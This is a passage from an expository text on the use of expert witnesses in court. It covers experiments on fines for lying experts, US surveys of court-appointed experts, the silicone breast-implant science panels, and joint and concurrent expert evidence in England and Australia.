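- a fine of $15, $5 or $1 for lying
- a check, always or half the time, in which the experimenter replaced any false statement with the right answer, sometimes also fining the liar $1 or $2
- an exchange of reasons, in which each expert could give up to three reasons, free or for $1 each, and the subjects read a transcript.

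A successful lie was worth at most $11 to the hostile expert, who would gain $5.50 instead of losing it. A $15 fine therefore made lying unprofitable. A $1 fine should have been a much weaker deterrent, because an expert who misled just two people would still come out ahead.

Boudreau and McCubbins divided the subjects at the median SAT maths score. The stronger half had scored at least 680 and the weaker half no more than 660. The researchers called a problem hard if fewer than half of the control group got it right. The table shows their estimates of average earnings in cents per problem.

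| | Weaker subjects | Stronger subjects | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Statements always checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Checked half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Checked half the time, $1 fine | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
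| Checked half the time, $2 fine | 29 | 39 | 45 | 14 |
| Free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Exchange at $1 a reason | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

For a subject who answered every problem, average earnings of 7 cents would mean getting 57% right, and 35 cents would mean 85%. Competing experts alone did not help the weaker subjects, who earned 7 cents with them and 9 cents without. A $15 fine brought the weaker subjects' earnings to within a cent of the stronger subjects', and a $1 fine had nearly the same effect. The effect was larger than Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted, since they expected the smaller fines to leave a gap.

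Their conclusion that exchanging reasons also closed the gap is less secure. When each reason cost $1, stronger subjects still earned 11 cents more than weaker ones, almost the same as the 12-cent gap with competition alone. The 11-cent gap was not statistically significant, but the estimate was less precise, with a plausible range from −2 to 24 cents. Still, the exchange clearly helped weaker subjects, who earned more than three times as much as they did when the experts only recommended an answer.

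The benefit of exchanging reasons came from the easy problems, where average earnings rose from 25 cents with competition alone to 41 or 45 cents. On hard problems, earnings barely changed, at 12 cents compared with 13. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most subjects could not follow the harder arguments, or that the experts accused each other of lying. The result is discouraging for courts, which call experts because they find the problem hard.

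Some of the other estimates are erratic. With checks half the time, subjects lost money on hard problems, did very well when the experimenters added a $1 fine, and did much worse with a $2 fine, although a larger fine should not make people less accurate. Subjects who heard experts answered only some of the control group's problems, so a few unusual questions may be responsible. The figures are also predictions from a statistical model rather than simple averages. With the $15 fine, for example, both skill groups were estimated to have earned about 35 cents per problem, although earnings were at least 40 cents on both easy and hard problems. The large differences in the table are more reliable than the small ones.

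### Why the fines and the reasons worked

*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) is a companion analysis of these experiments, which involved 324 students. The $1 fine made experts 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth, about the same effect as the $15 fine (44 points). Checks without a fine had no significant effect on honesty, perhaps because experts lost nothing when caught lying.

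The exchange of reasons helped subjects without making the experts more honest. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied. When reasons were free, subjects were still 44 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose the right answer. Because the experts' recommendations always conflicted, the subjects must have learned from the reasons. This is some evidence for Goldman's view that a lay person can learn from hearing experts argue, at least when the question is not much beyond her ability.

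The 2008 analysis also found a benefit of plain competition that does not show up in average earnings. When both experts recommended the same answer, subjects tended to believe them, which was sensible because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. When both told the truth, subjects were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. The joint statement in concurrent evidence similarly shows a judge where the experts agree, though agreement is less reliable in court because real experts have not seen the right answer.

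The fines and checks would be difficult to copy in court, because they depend on an experimenter who already knows the answer. Boudreau and McCubbins compare the fines to penalties for perjury and the checks to cross-examination, but a cross-examiner cannot replace a false statement with the truth. Of the three additions, only the exchange of reasons can be used without someone who already knows the answer, and on hard problems it did no better than competition alone.

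Listeners must also know about a penalty for it to make them trust the speaker. The experimenters explained the fines to their subjects and quizzed them to check that they understood. Outside the laboratory, people may not think about penalties at all. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan 2010) reports a large number of experiments, many in national surveys, in which some political claims were described as testimony to Congress or a court. This rarely made a significant difference to how people responded. Jurors who watch an expert take the oath may be more impressed than people answering a survey, but they still have to guess how much she would lose by exaggerating.

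## What happened when American judges appointed experts

In 1988 the Federal Judicial Center sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, only 86, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging, who published the results in 1993, estimated that these judges had made about 225 appointments in total. Just over half of the 86 had appointed an expert only once, while one judge had done so more than 20 times.

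Of the 385 judges who answered a second question, 87% thought that a court-appointed expert could help in at least some kinds of case. Cecil and Willging then interviewed 68 of the judges who had made appointments. Almost two-thirds of the appointed experts were doctors in injury cases, engineers in patent and trade-secret cases, or accountants in commercial cases. The others included a geneticist who examined a strain of seed corn and a theologian who testified about secular humanism.

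Judges mostly appointed experts because they could not decide the case without help. Of the 45 judges who had appointed an expert only once, 27 described a case with experts on both sides, who often contradicted each other on nearly every issue. In another 13 cases, at least one side had no expert, usually because it could not afford one. In one case, a family blamed contaminated water for its injuries, but its lawyer hired no expert to show that the children had been harmed. The judge could have ruled for the defendant immediately, and suggested that he would have if no children had been involved. In economic models of competing experts, both sides have an expert, but here the judge appointed one to make up for the one the family lacked.

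Settlement was a less common motive. Most of the judges who had made several appointments had settlement in mind, and about a third of those who had made only one had used the threat of an appointment to push the parties to settle. A judge who had never appointed an expert said that raising the possibility was enough to make lawyers settle or tone down their own experts. The drafters of Rule 706 had hoped for this effect, which does not show up in a count of appointments.

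### Why appointments are rare

Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges, including 18 who had never appointed an expert, why so few of their colleagues used the rule. Judges could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such an unusual step | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty of finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty of paying the expert | 14 |
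| The judge recognises the need too late | 13 |
| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

The kinds of case that judges thought suitable were uncommon. About half of those who answered the questionnaire named patent cases, but of the 9,263 federal civil cases that ended during or after a trial in the year to June 1990, only 96 concerned patents. Judges respected the adversarial system partly on principle and partly because they doubted their own ability. One judge, a former litigator, did not see why he would be better than the lawyers at finding a first-rate expert.

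A judge who realizes late that she needs an expert has the most difficulty in a jury trial. The parties seldom suggest an appointment (the judge raised the idea in 54 of 61 cases), so she may not learn how far apart their experts are until the trial is about to start. In a trial without a jury, she can postpone the hearing for a few weeks while she finds an expert. Jurors cannot easily wait, and only one judge had made such a late appointment in a jury trial, choosing a handwriting analyst whom the court already knew.

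Only six of the 66 judges who had appointed an expert reported any difficulty finding one, although this figure would leave out any judges who looked for an expert and gave up. Part of the explanation is that judges used personal or professional contacts in 29 cases. Some appointed friends or former law clerks, and one took suggestions from his wife, who worked in the field. Cecil and Willging found no sign that this had caused harm, but they doubted that a judge's acquaintances would reliably supply neutral or even well-informed experts. Their doubt is a practical version of Brewer's objection, because the judge is trusting an expert whom she was not qualified to choose.

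One judge called it "a bitter pill" for a party to pay for testimony that damaged its own case, and some parties refused until the judge held a hearing and ordered them to pay. Getting the expert paid is harder when one side is poor. The judge may then charge the other side the whole fee, but most judges were reluctant to do so unless the poorer party's claim had shown some merit. Cecil and Willging found only six appointments in cases where a party could not pay, three of them in prisoners' complaints about prison conditions.

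Later surveys show no large increase. Jurs (2013), in *Utilization of Rules 614 and 706 in Fact-Finding*, surveyed judges in the main trial courts of Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota. Of the 118 who replied, 58% had questioned a party's expert from the bench, but only 22% had ever appointed an expert, and four had done so often. The 22% is close to the earlier 20%, though a survey of state judges in the Midwest cannot show whether federal judges had changed. Jurs also reports a 1998 survey in which 74% of federal judges said they would never consider appointing an expert. Judges apparently value the procedure more in general than for their own use. However, CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* reports Cecil's view that appointments of expert panels were rare but increasing somewhat.

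### What it means that outcomes matched the advice

The best-known finding of the 1993 study is that the disputed issue was usually resolved in a way consistent with the expert's advice or testimony. When Cecil and Willging asked whether this had happened, 51 of the 58 answers were yes and two were no. In two other cases the expert had only explained the issues, and in three the judge had combined the expert's information with other material.

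This does not show that the experts caused the outcomes. Suppose that each case had two possible answers and that the court would have reached the expert's answer 80% of the time without her. About 46 of the 58 outcomes would then have matched her advice even if nobody had listened to it. If the court would have reached her answer only half the time, about 29 would have matched. The real figure may have been closer to half, because judges usually appointed an expert when they could not choose between the parties' experts or had no credible evidence. Cecil and Willging point out that almost any competent opinion will tip the balance in such a case. The experts may therefore have had great influence without anybody deferring to them unduly.

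The judges' own accounts of the expert's influence were mixed. Twenty-one of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor or even the most important one, and seven of those 21 cases had settled. One judge had doubted the claimant's expert until the court-appointed expert confirmed what he said. Others gave court-appointed experts more credence simply because they were neutral.

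The figure is even weaker evidence that the outcomes were right. If the experts had been wrong in ten of the 51 cases, the survey would have counted ten wrong outcomes as consistent with their advice. Most of the judges had no independent way to tell whether the expert was wrong.

The asbestos trials have the same limitation. Carl Rubin, the judge who had made more than 20 appointments, appointed a medical expert whenever the parties' doctors flatly disagreed about whether a worker had an asbestos-related disease. Rubin called the expert himself and asked how the expert had prepared, whether the expert had an opinion about the disease and what it was. The side hurt by the answer could then cross-examine the expert. In 13 of 16 cases the jury agreed with the court's expert. Measuring how much the expert changed jurors' minds would require verdicts from juries that heard the same two party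 doctors without the court's expert. Whether the expert was right could be checked only against a better diagnosis.

Another set of trials is stronger evidence of influence. Many workers claimed that conditions at work had made them ill, and a court-appointed doctor examined every one of them. In each case the jury's verdict agreed with the doctor's opinion, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the defendant. Sympathy for one side could not produce that pattern, so the jurors were either following the doctor or responding to the same medical facts.

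In one case, plaintiffs tried to stop the construction of a school for children with multiple disabilities, claiming that the site lay on a seismic fault. Distinguished experts testified on both sides, but the judge thought they had become advocates. He could have applied the burden of proof and ruled against the plaintiffs, but this seemed unfair to him because the defendants had refused access for tests that might have proved the claim. He also did not want to settle a question of children's safety by default. After the trial had ended, he reopened it and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead.

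Here the expert told the court how to find the answer, and the judge could make the parties cooperate. The party experts could presumably have proposed useful tests too, but the plaintiffs' expert could not get onto the site, and the defendants had little reason to look for unfavorable evidence. Once the results came in, the judge did not have to weigh one expert's authority against another's.

### Four advisers in Oregon

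The fullest record of court-appointed experts comes from the lawsuits over silicone-gel breast implants. By the mid-1990s thousands of women were claiming that implants had given them connective tissue diseases, such as lupus, or had disturbed their immune systems. In *Neutral Science Panels*, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) followed two attempts to get neutral advice on the science, one in Oregon and one for federal courts across the country.

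About 70 of the cases were before Judge Robert Jones in Oregon in 1996. The manufacturers filed 25 joint motions asking him to exclude the women's experts under *Daubert*. Jones decided to appoint technical advisers to help him rule on the motions. To find them he turned to his first cousin, Richard Jones, a biochemist and former acting president of the state's medical university. The lawyers did not object, though several later complained that they had little say in choosing the advisers and knew little about them.

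Richard Jones started with about 75 candidates. Few immunologists and toxicologists were available, and many had worked for the manufacturers. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists, who treat diseases of the joints and connective tissue, had ruled themselves out by endorsing a newspaper article that said implants were harmless, so he recruited one from Seattle. He never found a willing toxicologist, so the judge appointed a chemist, who joined after the main hearing and had only a few weeks to write his report.

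At that four-day hearing, the parties' experts explained their views in narrative form, one field at a time, and the lawyers, the judge and the advisers questioned them. The advisers then received videotaped arguments and boxes of articles from each side. The judge asked them in writing whether each expert's opinion rested on accepted reasoning and reliable data, whether the methods and data supported the conclusions, and whether the data applied to the diseases in question. He also asked what other evidence could justify a conclusion if the studies of large groups of patients were missing or inconclusive.

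The Supreme Court had said in *Daubert* that judges should examine an expert's methods and not his conclusions. This instruction confused the scientific advisers, who could not separate the two because a sound method can still be the wrong one for the conclusion somebody draws from it. In 1997 the Court accepted that conclusions and methods "are not entirely distinct from one another".

The advisers reported after about four months. Three found little scientific support for the opinions of the women's experts. The epidemiologist disagreed in part, because he thought the women's epidemiologists had generally reasoned in ways their field accepts. The judge still excluded the epidemiologists' testimony, holding in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (federal district court in Oregon, 18 December 1996) that none of the 16 studies they relied on showed a large enough increase in risk to prove causation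 under Oregon law.

Such a threshold follows from the standard of proof, which requires a claimant to show that the implant probably caused her illness. If implants raised the risk of a disease by half, 100 of every 150 women with implants who fell ill would have done so anyway, so the implant would probably not be the cause in any given case. The judge could therefore accept his adviser's opinion of the methods and still rule the other way, because the legal question was different from the scientific one.

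The advisers and the special master who recruited them cost about $76,000 in total, or roughly $1,100 per case. The judge had expected the federal courts to pay, but they refused, and the parties paid instead.

The women's lawyers had also asked for the protections of Rule 706. The judge granted some of them, including a chance to question the advisers, but only about the scientific basis of their reports. Almost all of the women's lawyers found this inadequate, as did some of the manufacturers' lawyers and one adviser, who thought the parties should have been able to depose him. But another adviser had agreed to serve after the judge assured her that he planned no such hearing. Fewer scientists may be willing to help if they know they will face full cross-examination.

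### The national science panel

Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama was preparing more than 27,000 federal implant cases for trial. When a manufacturer suggested a national panel of experts in 1994, he declined because it would be expensive and the science was changing quickly. By 1996 the two sides had switched positions. The committee of lawyers representing the women nationally now wanted a panel, because it feared that judges like Jones would appoint local panels and exclude the women's experts court by court. One committee member called the request an act of desperation. The manufacturers objected that a judge who only prepared cases for trial had no power to appoint trial witnesses. Pointer disagreed and appointed the panel under Rule 706. It was the first of its kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wars of 'Expert Witnesses' May Be Headed for a Truce*.

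A selection panel of six people, including a law professor, a mathematician and several doctors, spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months. The panel wanted active researchers who had no significant ties to the parties and had not taken a position on implants, so it excluded everybody who had studied the effects of implants. Telephone conversations did not reliably reveal conflicts of interest. One candidate said by telephone that he had none, then declined to sign a form saying so and revealed that six months earlier he had testified for a manufacturer and received a five-figure fee. The panel eventually nominated an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist, all of whom had refused at least once.

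The judge asked the four scientists how far existing research gave a reliable and reasonable basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue diseases or immune problems. He also asked whether other qualified people in their fields could legitimately disagree with their answers. This second question addresses the danger that a neutral expert will present one school's view as the whole profession's, and any judge who appoints an expert could ask it.

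One of the women's lawyers objected to another part of the instructions, in which Pointer told the scientists to apply the standards of proof of their own fields. Scientists usually want more certainty before accepting a cause than a civil court does, so a neutral scientist who says that research has not established a link may be applying a stricter standard than the jury has to apply. The objection would matter most where the evidence was suggestive but incomplete.

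The recruiters had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year, but the process took three years from selection to the last testimony. The parties submitted more than 35 feet of documents before the judge had them rank the most important articles. Nobody chaired the panel. The judge appointed a lawyer to look after the scientists. The lawyer tried to route their conversations through his office to keep them confidential, but the scientists found this awkward and soon telephoned and emailed each other directly.

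In their November 1998 report, the scientists agreed that the claimed link had no reliable scientific basis. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The toxicologist concluded from animal studies that silicone did not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe. The immunologist and the rheumatologist criticised many of the studies they reviewed, for example because researchers had chosen unsuitable comparison groups or did not know when symptoms began relative to the operation. The report did not cover injuries to the breast itself, such as disfigurement or tenderness.

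Lawyers for both sides then questioned the scientists on videotape, so that courts across the country could use the testimony. The questioning took place in February 1999 and over eight days in April. Some of the scientists had expected the report to be their main task. They were also surprised when Pointer ruled that they had to hand over personal notes, including those in the margins of articles. Their lawyer warned that scientists would probably never agree to serve on such a panel again.

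The questioning revealed that one member, while serving on the panel, had asked a manufacturer for money to support a professional conference on an unrelated subject. The screening had missed this. Members had signed a form with instructions to report any new conflict to the selection panel, but the selection panel had since dissolved. The women's lawyers asked Pointer to disqualify the member and withdraw the whole report. He refused, ruling that the member's work was objective and that the instructions had been ambiguous, but he let the lawyers cross-examine the member about the request at length on the videotape. Pointer later said that he should have given written instructions on conflicts and repeated them, and that at least one of the four members would not have served under a stricter definition of conflict.

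The panel cost nearly $1 million, most of it public money, and the parties paid more than $1 million for the scientists' lawyers. Together, that comes to about $75 for each of the 27,000 cases, far less per case than in Oregon. The same sum would be too much to spend on a single ordinary lawsuit, and Hooper and colleagues recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases.

The implant panels are better evidence of accuracy than anything in the 1993 survey. Hooper and colleagues report that independent groups of scientists later examined related questions and reached conclusions consistent with those of both panels. These groups probably read many of the same studies, so they could have made the same mistakes, but neither judge had appointed them. The panels' effect on the lawsuits is less certain. In 2001 there were early signs that the national report was encouraging settlements, but the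 videotapes were still not ready for use at trial nearly two years after the testimony. Lawyers' opinions of the report depended largely on which side it helped.

*Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* criticises some people's faith in court-appointed panels, arguing that such formulaic solutions ignore the circumstances in which scientific evidence is produced. A panel that reviews published research can do no better than the studies someone has chosen to fund and carry out. The breast implant panel's immunologist found many of the available studies inadequate but had no power to order better ones. The judge in the school case had that power, but testing the ground under a building is much quicker than studying thousands of patients.

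### Judge Posner's economists

Richard Posner, an appeals judge who sometimes presided over trials, was among the strongest supporters of Rule 706. In 2002 he advised a trial judge in a price-fixing case to appoint an economist rather than remain "completely at the mercy of the parties' warring experts". Posner accepted that jurors might not fully understand a neutral expert, but thought they would at least know that he had no reason to favor either side and could take his testimony partly on faith.

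The economist J. Gregory Sidak, in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013), describes two patent cases in which Posner nominated him to assess damages. He recommends many more such appointments and says that the benefits would surely exceed the costs. However, he does not compare results with and without a neutral expert, and as chairman of an economic consulting firm he has a professional interest in the conclusion.

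In *Apple v. Motorola*, Posner first asked the companies to agree on an expert. They could not, and in February 2012, more than a year after the case began, he nominated Sidak. Apple objected within three days. Sidak had published views on a licensing question that the companies disputed, and he had written articles with one of Motorola's experts. Posner was confident that Sidak would be unbiased but decided to look for somebody else. He ordered the companies' own experts to name two candidates, and warned that if they failed, he would question them and the lawyers in court about why. The order produced an expert, who never filed a report. In May Posner ruled both sides' damages evidence inadmissible, and later dismissed the case.

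In the other case, *Brandeis University v. East Side Ovens*, Posner nominated Sidak early. Nobody objected, and Sidak delivered a 120-page report in time for the hearing on whether to admit the parties' experts.

Sidak attributes the difference to timing. He argues that once each side has developed its case, it will look for a "neutral" who resembles its own expert, and will agree to a name only if it thinks the other side has made a mistake. Early appointment probably does help, and judges in the 1993 survey who had appointed experts late often wished they had done so sooner. But Apple objected to what Sidak had written and to his co-authors, and it could have raised that objection at the start. Parties also aren't always so stubborn, since 18 of the 66 appointments in the earlier survey came from names that one or both sides had supplied.

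Sidak counted five cases up to March 2013 in which a court had publicly reported using a neutral economist, not including Posner's cases and the review of a huge settlement with Visa and MasterCard. In one of the five, *Oracle v. Google*, the parties' estimates of the damages ran from zero to $6.1 billion. Sidak thinks a list of vetted candidates would make appointments easier, and suggests that the Federal Judicial Center could keep it. He also points out that a neutral economist need not tell the jury what the damages are. She could explain the principles that the party experts share and identify the facts that divide them, which would leave the jury less to take on faith. Hand proposed something close to this in 1901.

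### Trial by witness

In 1980, a judge dealing with a claim against the Mirro Aluminum company warned of a "trial by witness". He thought jurors would find a court-appointed expert so impartial and objective that they would leave the decision to the expert. Cecil and Willging collected judges' impressions of 12 jury trials with such an expert. In nine, the expert seemed to have dominated the other experts' testimony. In two, the judge could not tell, and in one, the jury awarded a sum between the figures of the court's expert and a party's expert. Judges cannot see why a jury agreed with an expert, and mock-jury experiments have found less consistent deference. Still, the worry has some basis, particularly as most of the juries knew the court had appointed the expert.

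Justice Stephen Breyer argued for more appointments in a separate opinion in *General Electric v. Joiner*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision. Critics doubted that judges without scientific training could do the screening that *Daubert* requires. Breyer replied that the task would not prove "inordinately difficult" if judges used the help available to them. According to Jurs, he had in mind pretrial conferences, questions from the bench, neutral experts and special masters. Rubinfeld and Cecil describe a special master as someone who resolves part of a case and reports to the judge in writing. In *Joiner*, the Court also told appeal courts to defer to trial judges' rulings on expert evidence. This made mistaken rulings harder to correct on appeal, so it became more important for trial judges to get good advice before ruling.

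Breyer and the critics were mostly concerned with different stages of a case. An expert who helps the judge decide what evidence to admit can do so without appearing before the jury and overawing it. But her advice may prevent the jury from hearing the case. If the judge excludes every expert who says that implants cause disease, a woman who must prove that they do will lose before trial. After the Oregon ruling, a lawyer for women with implants, quoted by the law professor Kaye, complained that the judge was "playing super scientist or super-juror". Another of the women's lawyers said that they had supported the national panel because it was their last chance of getting jury trials.

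Whether this was a loss depends on whether the experts were right. If the research gave no sound basis for the claims, lay jurors would have had to choose between experts on a question with a fairly clear answer, much as Judge Shoob did in *Wells*. If the experts were wrong, their mistake could have affected thousands of cases in the same direction, while separate juries would at least have made different mistakes. The more cases a neutral opinion is likely to decide, the more reason there is to let the parties challenge it first. Pointer let them question the experts on videotape for eight days, in addition to the earlier questioning. In Oregon, the lawyers questioned the advisers at a single hearing, three days after the advisers had submitted their reports.

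## How joint and concurrent experts have worked in England and Australia

American judges may appoint neutral experts but seldom do, whereas in England Lord Woolf tried to make such experts an ordinary part of civil cases. Woolf, a senior judge who began reviewing the civil courts in 1994, thought uncontrolled adversarial behaviour was the main cause of the courts' cost and delay. He complained that experts who had once been independent were now "hired guns". His inquiry's 1996 consultation paper on expert evidence reports that lawyers pressed experts to "improve" their reports, and that when a court ordered opposing experts to meet, some lawyers told theirs not to agree on anything.

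In his interim report of June 1995, Woolf proposed that the parties to most claims below £10,000 should normally share an expert, who would report in writing and not testify. In larger cases, a judge could appoint an expert without the parties' consent and limit their power to call their own experts.

Lawyers objected that a court's expert would take over the judge's job, that courts would not know whom to choose, and that experts on an approved list would become professional witnesses and lose touch with their fields. They also predicted that parties would still hire their own experts, so sharing one would save nothing. Woolf accepted that some cases might have three experts, but thought the neutral one would usually be worth the fee by helping the parties to settle or the judge to decide.

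Resistance continued, with some lawyers in medical negligence cases willing to accept a shared expert on the amount of damages but not on whether the doctor was at fault. According to Formby's *Single joint experts*, Woolf conceded in his 1996 final report that a significant shift towards single experts was unrealistic in the short term. He asked only that parties and judges always consider one, which is why the English rules leave the choice to the judge.

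### What lawyers did with the new rules

The rules took effect in April 1999. Two years later, for *More Civil Justice?* (2002), Goriely, Moorhead and Abrams interviewed 54 lawyers, insurers and claims managers who dealt with personal injury, medical negligence or housing repairs. They also compared about 150 personal injury files that solicitors closed before the reforms with about 150 that the same firms opened and closed afterwards. The later files could include only claims that had ended quickly, so the comparison covers small cases.

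People in all three fields said that experts had become less partisan and that lawyers had stopped using those with a reputation for favouring one side. Many solicitors were relieved to see them go. The use of joint experts probably does not explain most of this improvement, because experts working for one party also became less partisan. The reforms also required every expert to put the court first and to disclose the substance of their instructions.

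Small injury claims had their own procedure, in which the claimant's solicitor proposed one or more doctors, the insurer could object to any of them, and the solicitor then instructed one of the rest. Insurers had expected to share control of this "agreed" expert, but they rarely did. The solicitor could ask the doctor for changes without telling the insurer and could withhold an unhelpful report. In the later files, Goriely and colleagues found five cases in which the doctor had changed the first report at the solicitor's request without the defendant's knowledge, and six in which the solicitor had withheld a report. These are small numbers in a sample of about 150, but they show that a party can still select what the other side sees after both sides have agreed on an expert.

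Asking the insurer for objections also took time. The median wait before a solicitor instructed a doctor rose by 46 days. The median time from the doctor's report to settlement fell from 170 days to 123, so the total time hardly changed. The cost of a simple claim rose slightly faster than inflation. These figures do not isolate the effect of the new rules on experts, because legal aid for injury claims was ending and insurers were merging and reorganising at about the same time.

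In medical negligence cases, each side almost always kept its own experts on fault. In large claims, the parties also commonly kept separate experts on the most controversial parts of the damages, such as the claimant's overall care, and sometimes shared experts on secondary parts. Some solicitors admitted agreeing to joint reports to "play to the gallery", meaning to impress the judge.

### The rise and fall of joint instructions

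The UK Register of Expert Witnesses' *Civil Litigation and the Expert Witness* (2022) reports from the register's surveys of experts that the average expert received three joint instructions a year in 1999 and 12 in 2001. The table shows later averages per expert, with the joint share calculated from the two columns before it.

| Year | Reports for one party | Joint reports | Joint share |
|---|---|---|---|
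| 2005 | 54 | 15 | 22% |
| 2009 | 57 | 15 | 21% |
| 2013 | 55 | 8 | 13% |
| 2017 | 47 | 5 | 10% |
| 2021 | 42 | 5 | 11% |

Joint reports fell by two-thirds between 2005 and 2021, while reports for one party fell by less than a quarter, so a general shortage of work would not explain the decline in joint reports. The share of experts who had recently worked as a joint expert fell from 73% in 2011 to 55% in the two years to August 2021. These figures come from surveys of experts on one register and do not measure the courts' caseload, so a change in who answered could account for part of the fall.

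The register contains no explanation. Formby, an accountant who works as an expert witness, finds that the type of case matters. He sees joint accountants fairly often in divorces, where the couple are dividing a fixed amount of money and the accountant may only have to value one business. In injury claims, he has seen little interest in them from either side. An accountant in those cases may have to estimate how a career or business would have developed without the accident, and the parties rarely agree even on which facts to assume.

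### Shadow experts

A party that has to share an expert may privately hire another, known as a shadow expert, who checks the shared expert's work but does not testify. Formby explains that a party's lawyers can question their own expert in confidence, and often learn from those conversations what the case is worth and when to settle. They cannot do this with a joint expert, but a shadow expert can interpret the joint report for them, suggest other figures, and tell them whether they have good enough grounds to ask the judge for a second expert.

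The savings from a joint expert can disappear if the parties also hire shadow experts. Suppose two party experts would cost £10,000 each. A joint expert might cost £12,000, because both sides write instructions and send questions, so the parties would save £8,000. If each side then pays a shadow expert £4,000, they save nothing, and the court hears from one expert instead of two for the same money.

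Goriely and colleagues had already found something similar in housing cases. Local councils employed surveyors, and when a council had to share an expert with a tenant, it asked its own surveyor to go through the joint report or meet the joint expert. The tenant usually had nobody to do the same. Councils said they would rather use their own surveyors openly, and the tenants' lawyers generally agreed, because councils settled more readily on the advice of someone they trusted. Several people thought joint inspections, where the two sides' surveyors visited the property together, did more to encourage early settlement than joint experts did.

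When only one side checks a joint expert's work, the errors that remain can also favour that side. Suppose joint experts make serious mistakes in 20 cases out of 100, ten in favour of each side. If only the defendants have shadow experts, who catch half of the mistakes that hurt defendants, 15 mistakes remain, of which ten hurt claimants and five hurt defendants. Formby thinks few injured claimants could afford a shadow expert. He has also seen party accountants make serious calculation errors that would have led to quite different settlements if nobody had challenged them. He earns his living from this kind of work, but he has a fair point that nobody may notice the same error when a joint expert makes it.

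### Downes's case for keeping party experts

In a speech published by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2005), its president, Garry Downes, opposed single experts mainly because nobody could test their conclusions. The tribunal reviewed government decisions on matters such as veterans' pensions and compensation for injured public employees.

Downes took his main example from Hal Sperling, a retired judge who supported single experts. Sperling once had to decide whether a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in a patient's lungs. Two experts looked at the same X-ray. One said the substance was obviously there, and the other saw only normal variation. Sperling asked what a judge was supposed to do with such conflicting evidence. Downes replied that a judge should certainly not ask a single expert to decide, because that expert could have been either of the two, and the choice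 of expert would have determined the result.

This is persuasive if specialists are evenly divided, because chance would then determine which view a single expert gave, and the court would not know it. It is much less persuasive if nearly all specialists would read the X-ray the same way, because a single expert would then probably give the majority view. Downes thought specialists were normally divided in cases that reached court, because parties generally settle or abandon weak cases before a hearing. *Wells*, the spermicide case, suggests that some weak cases are still heard.

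He also asked why expert evidence should be special. Judges regularly decide which of two witnesses is right about what somebody said or which side of the road a car was on, and are sometimes wrong. Hand had answered this a century earlier. A judge learns from ordinary life how people see, remember and lie, but not how to read an X-ray.

Downes would allow a single expert for simple measurements, such as the background noise at a building site. He pointed out that even then the instrument might be faulty, and somebody has to choose when and where to use it. But how noisy the site will be after construction usually matters more, and he thought a judge would predict that better with several opinions.

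Downes was not surprised by early reports that single experts were working well. With only one expert, the evidence takes less time and the judge's task is easier, but "there is no way of testing whether the conclusions are correct". He preferred to keep the party experts and have them testify together.

### From wine and elephants to ordinary claims

*Concurrent Expert Evidence* (Jackson, 2016) traces the practice to Australia's Competition Tribunal, from which the Supreme Court of New South Wales adopted it. Australian judges had two reasons to want a change, expert bias and delay. In a 1999 survey described by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2004), more than a quarter of judges said they had encountered biased experts, and over a third ranked bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence. Delays arose because each side presented its whole case in turn, so weeks could pass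 between one expert's testimony and the reply, or months if the judge had to adjourn the trial.

The Federal Court of Australia changed its rules in 1998 to make concurrent evidence easier. The Supreme Court of New South Wales introduced conferences between experts for professional negligence cases in 1999, and the state's Land and Environment Court, which hears planning and environmental disputes, took the same approach. Peter McClellan, a judge of the Land and Environment Court who later moved to the Supreme Court, promoted concurrent evidence and also supported single experts.

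The largest reported savings came from a few very large cases. In 2001 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had to decide which wine producers could use the name Coonawarra. So many experts were due to testify that the hearing was originally expected to last six months. The tribunal heard them together and finished in five weeks.

Four years later, Downes heard a dispute over whether zoos in Melbourne and Sydney could import eight Asian elephants. Sixteen experts testified in four days, up to four at a time. Those who had worked in zoos tended to disagree with those who had studied animals in the wild. Two of the experts were in Britain, one working for an animal welfare charity and the other for an association of zoos. They could confer only by telephone, far from the lawyers, but they produced several pages on where they agreed and disagreed. They agreed on the limits of the existing research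 but differed over the benefits of breeding and importing elephants, so the tribunal could concentrate on that disagreement.

Most of the tribunal's cases were much smaller. Typically an injured employee or a veteran had one doctor and the government had another. The tribunal therefore ran a study in New South Wales to find out whether the method helped in everyday work. Its members, the people who decide the cases, selected suitable ones and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. By early 2004 they had returned 26 responses:

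| Question | Members' answers |
|---|---|
| Were they satisfied? | 18 very satisfied, 8 satisfied |
| Was it easier to compare the experts? | 24 of 26 said yes |
| Did it improve the decision-making process? | 24 of 26 said yes |
| Was the evidence more objective? | 21 of 26 said yes |
| Was the evidence of better quality? | 19 of 26 said yes |
| How long was the hearing? | 17 said the same as usual, 8 shorter, 1 longer |

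The members liked the procedure, although it did little to shorten their hearings. When the doctors did finish sooner, members estimated the saving at two hours or less. The procedure can save much more time with sixteen experts than with two doctors who would each have testified for only an hour or two.

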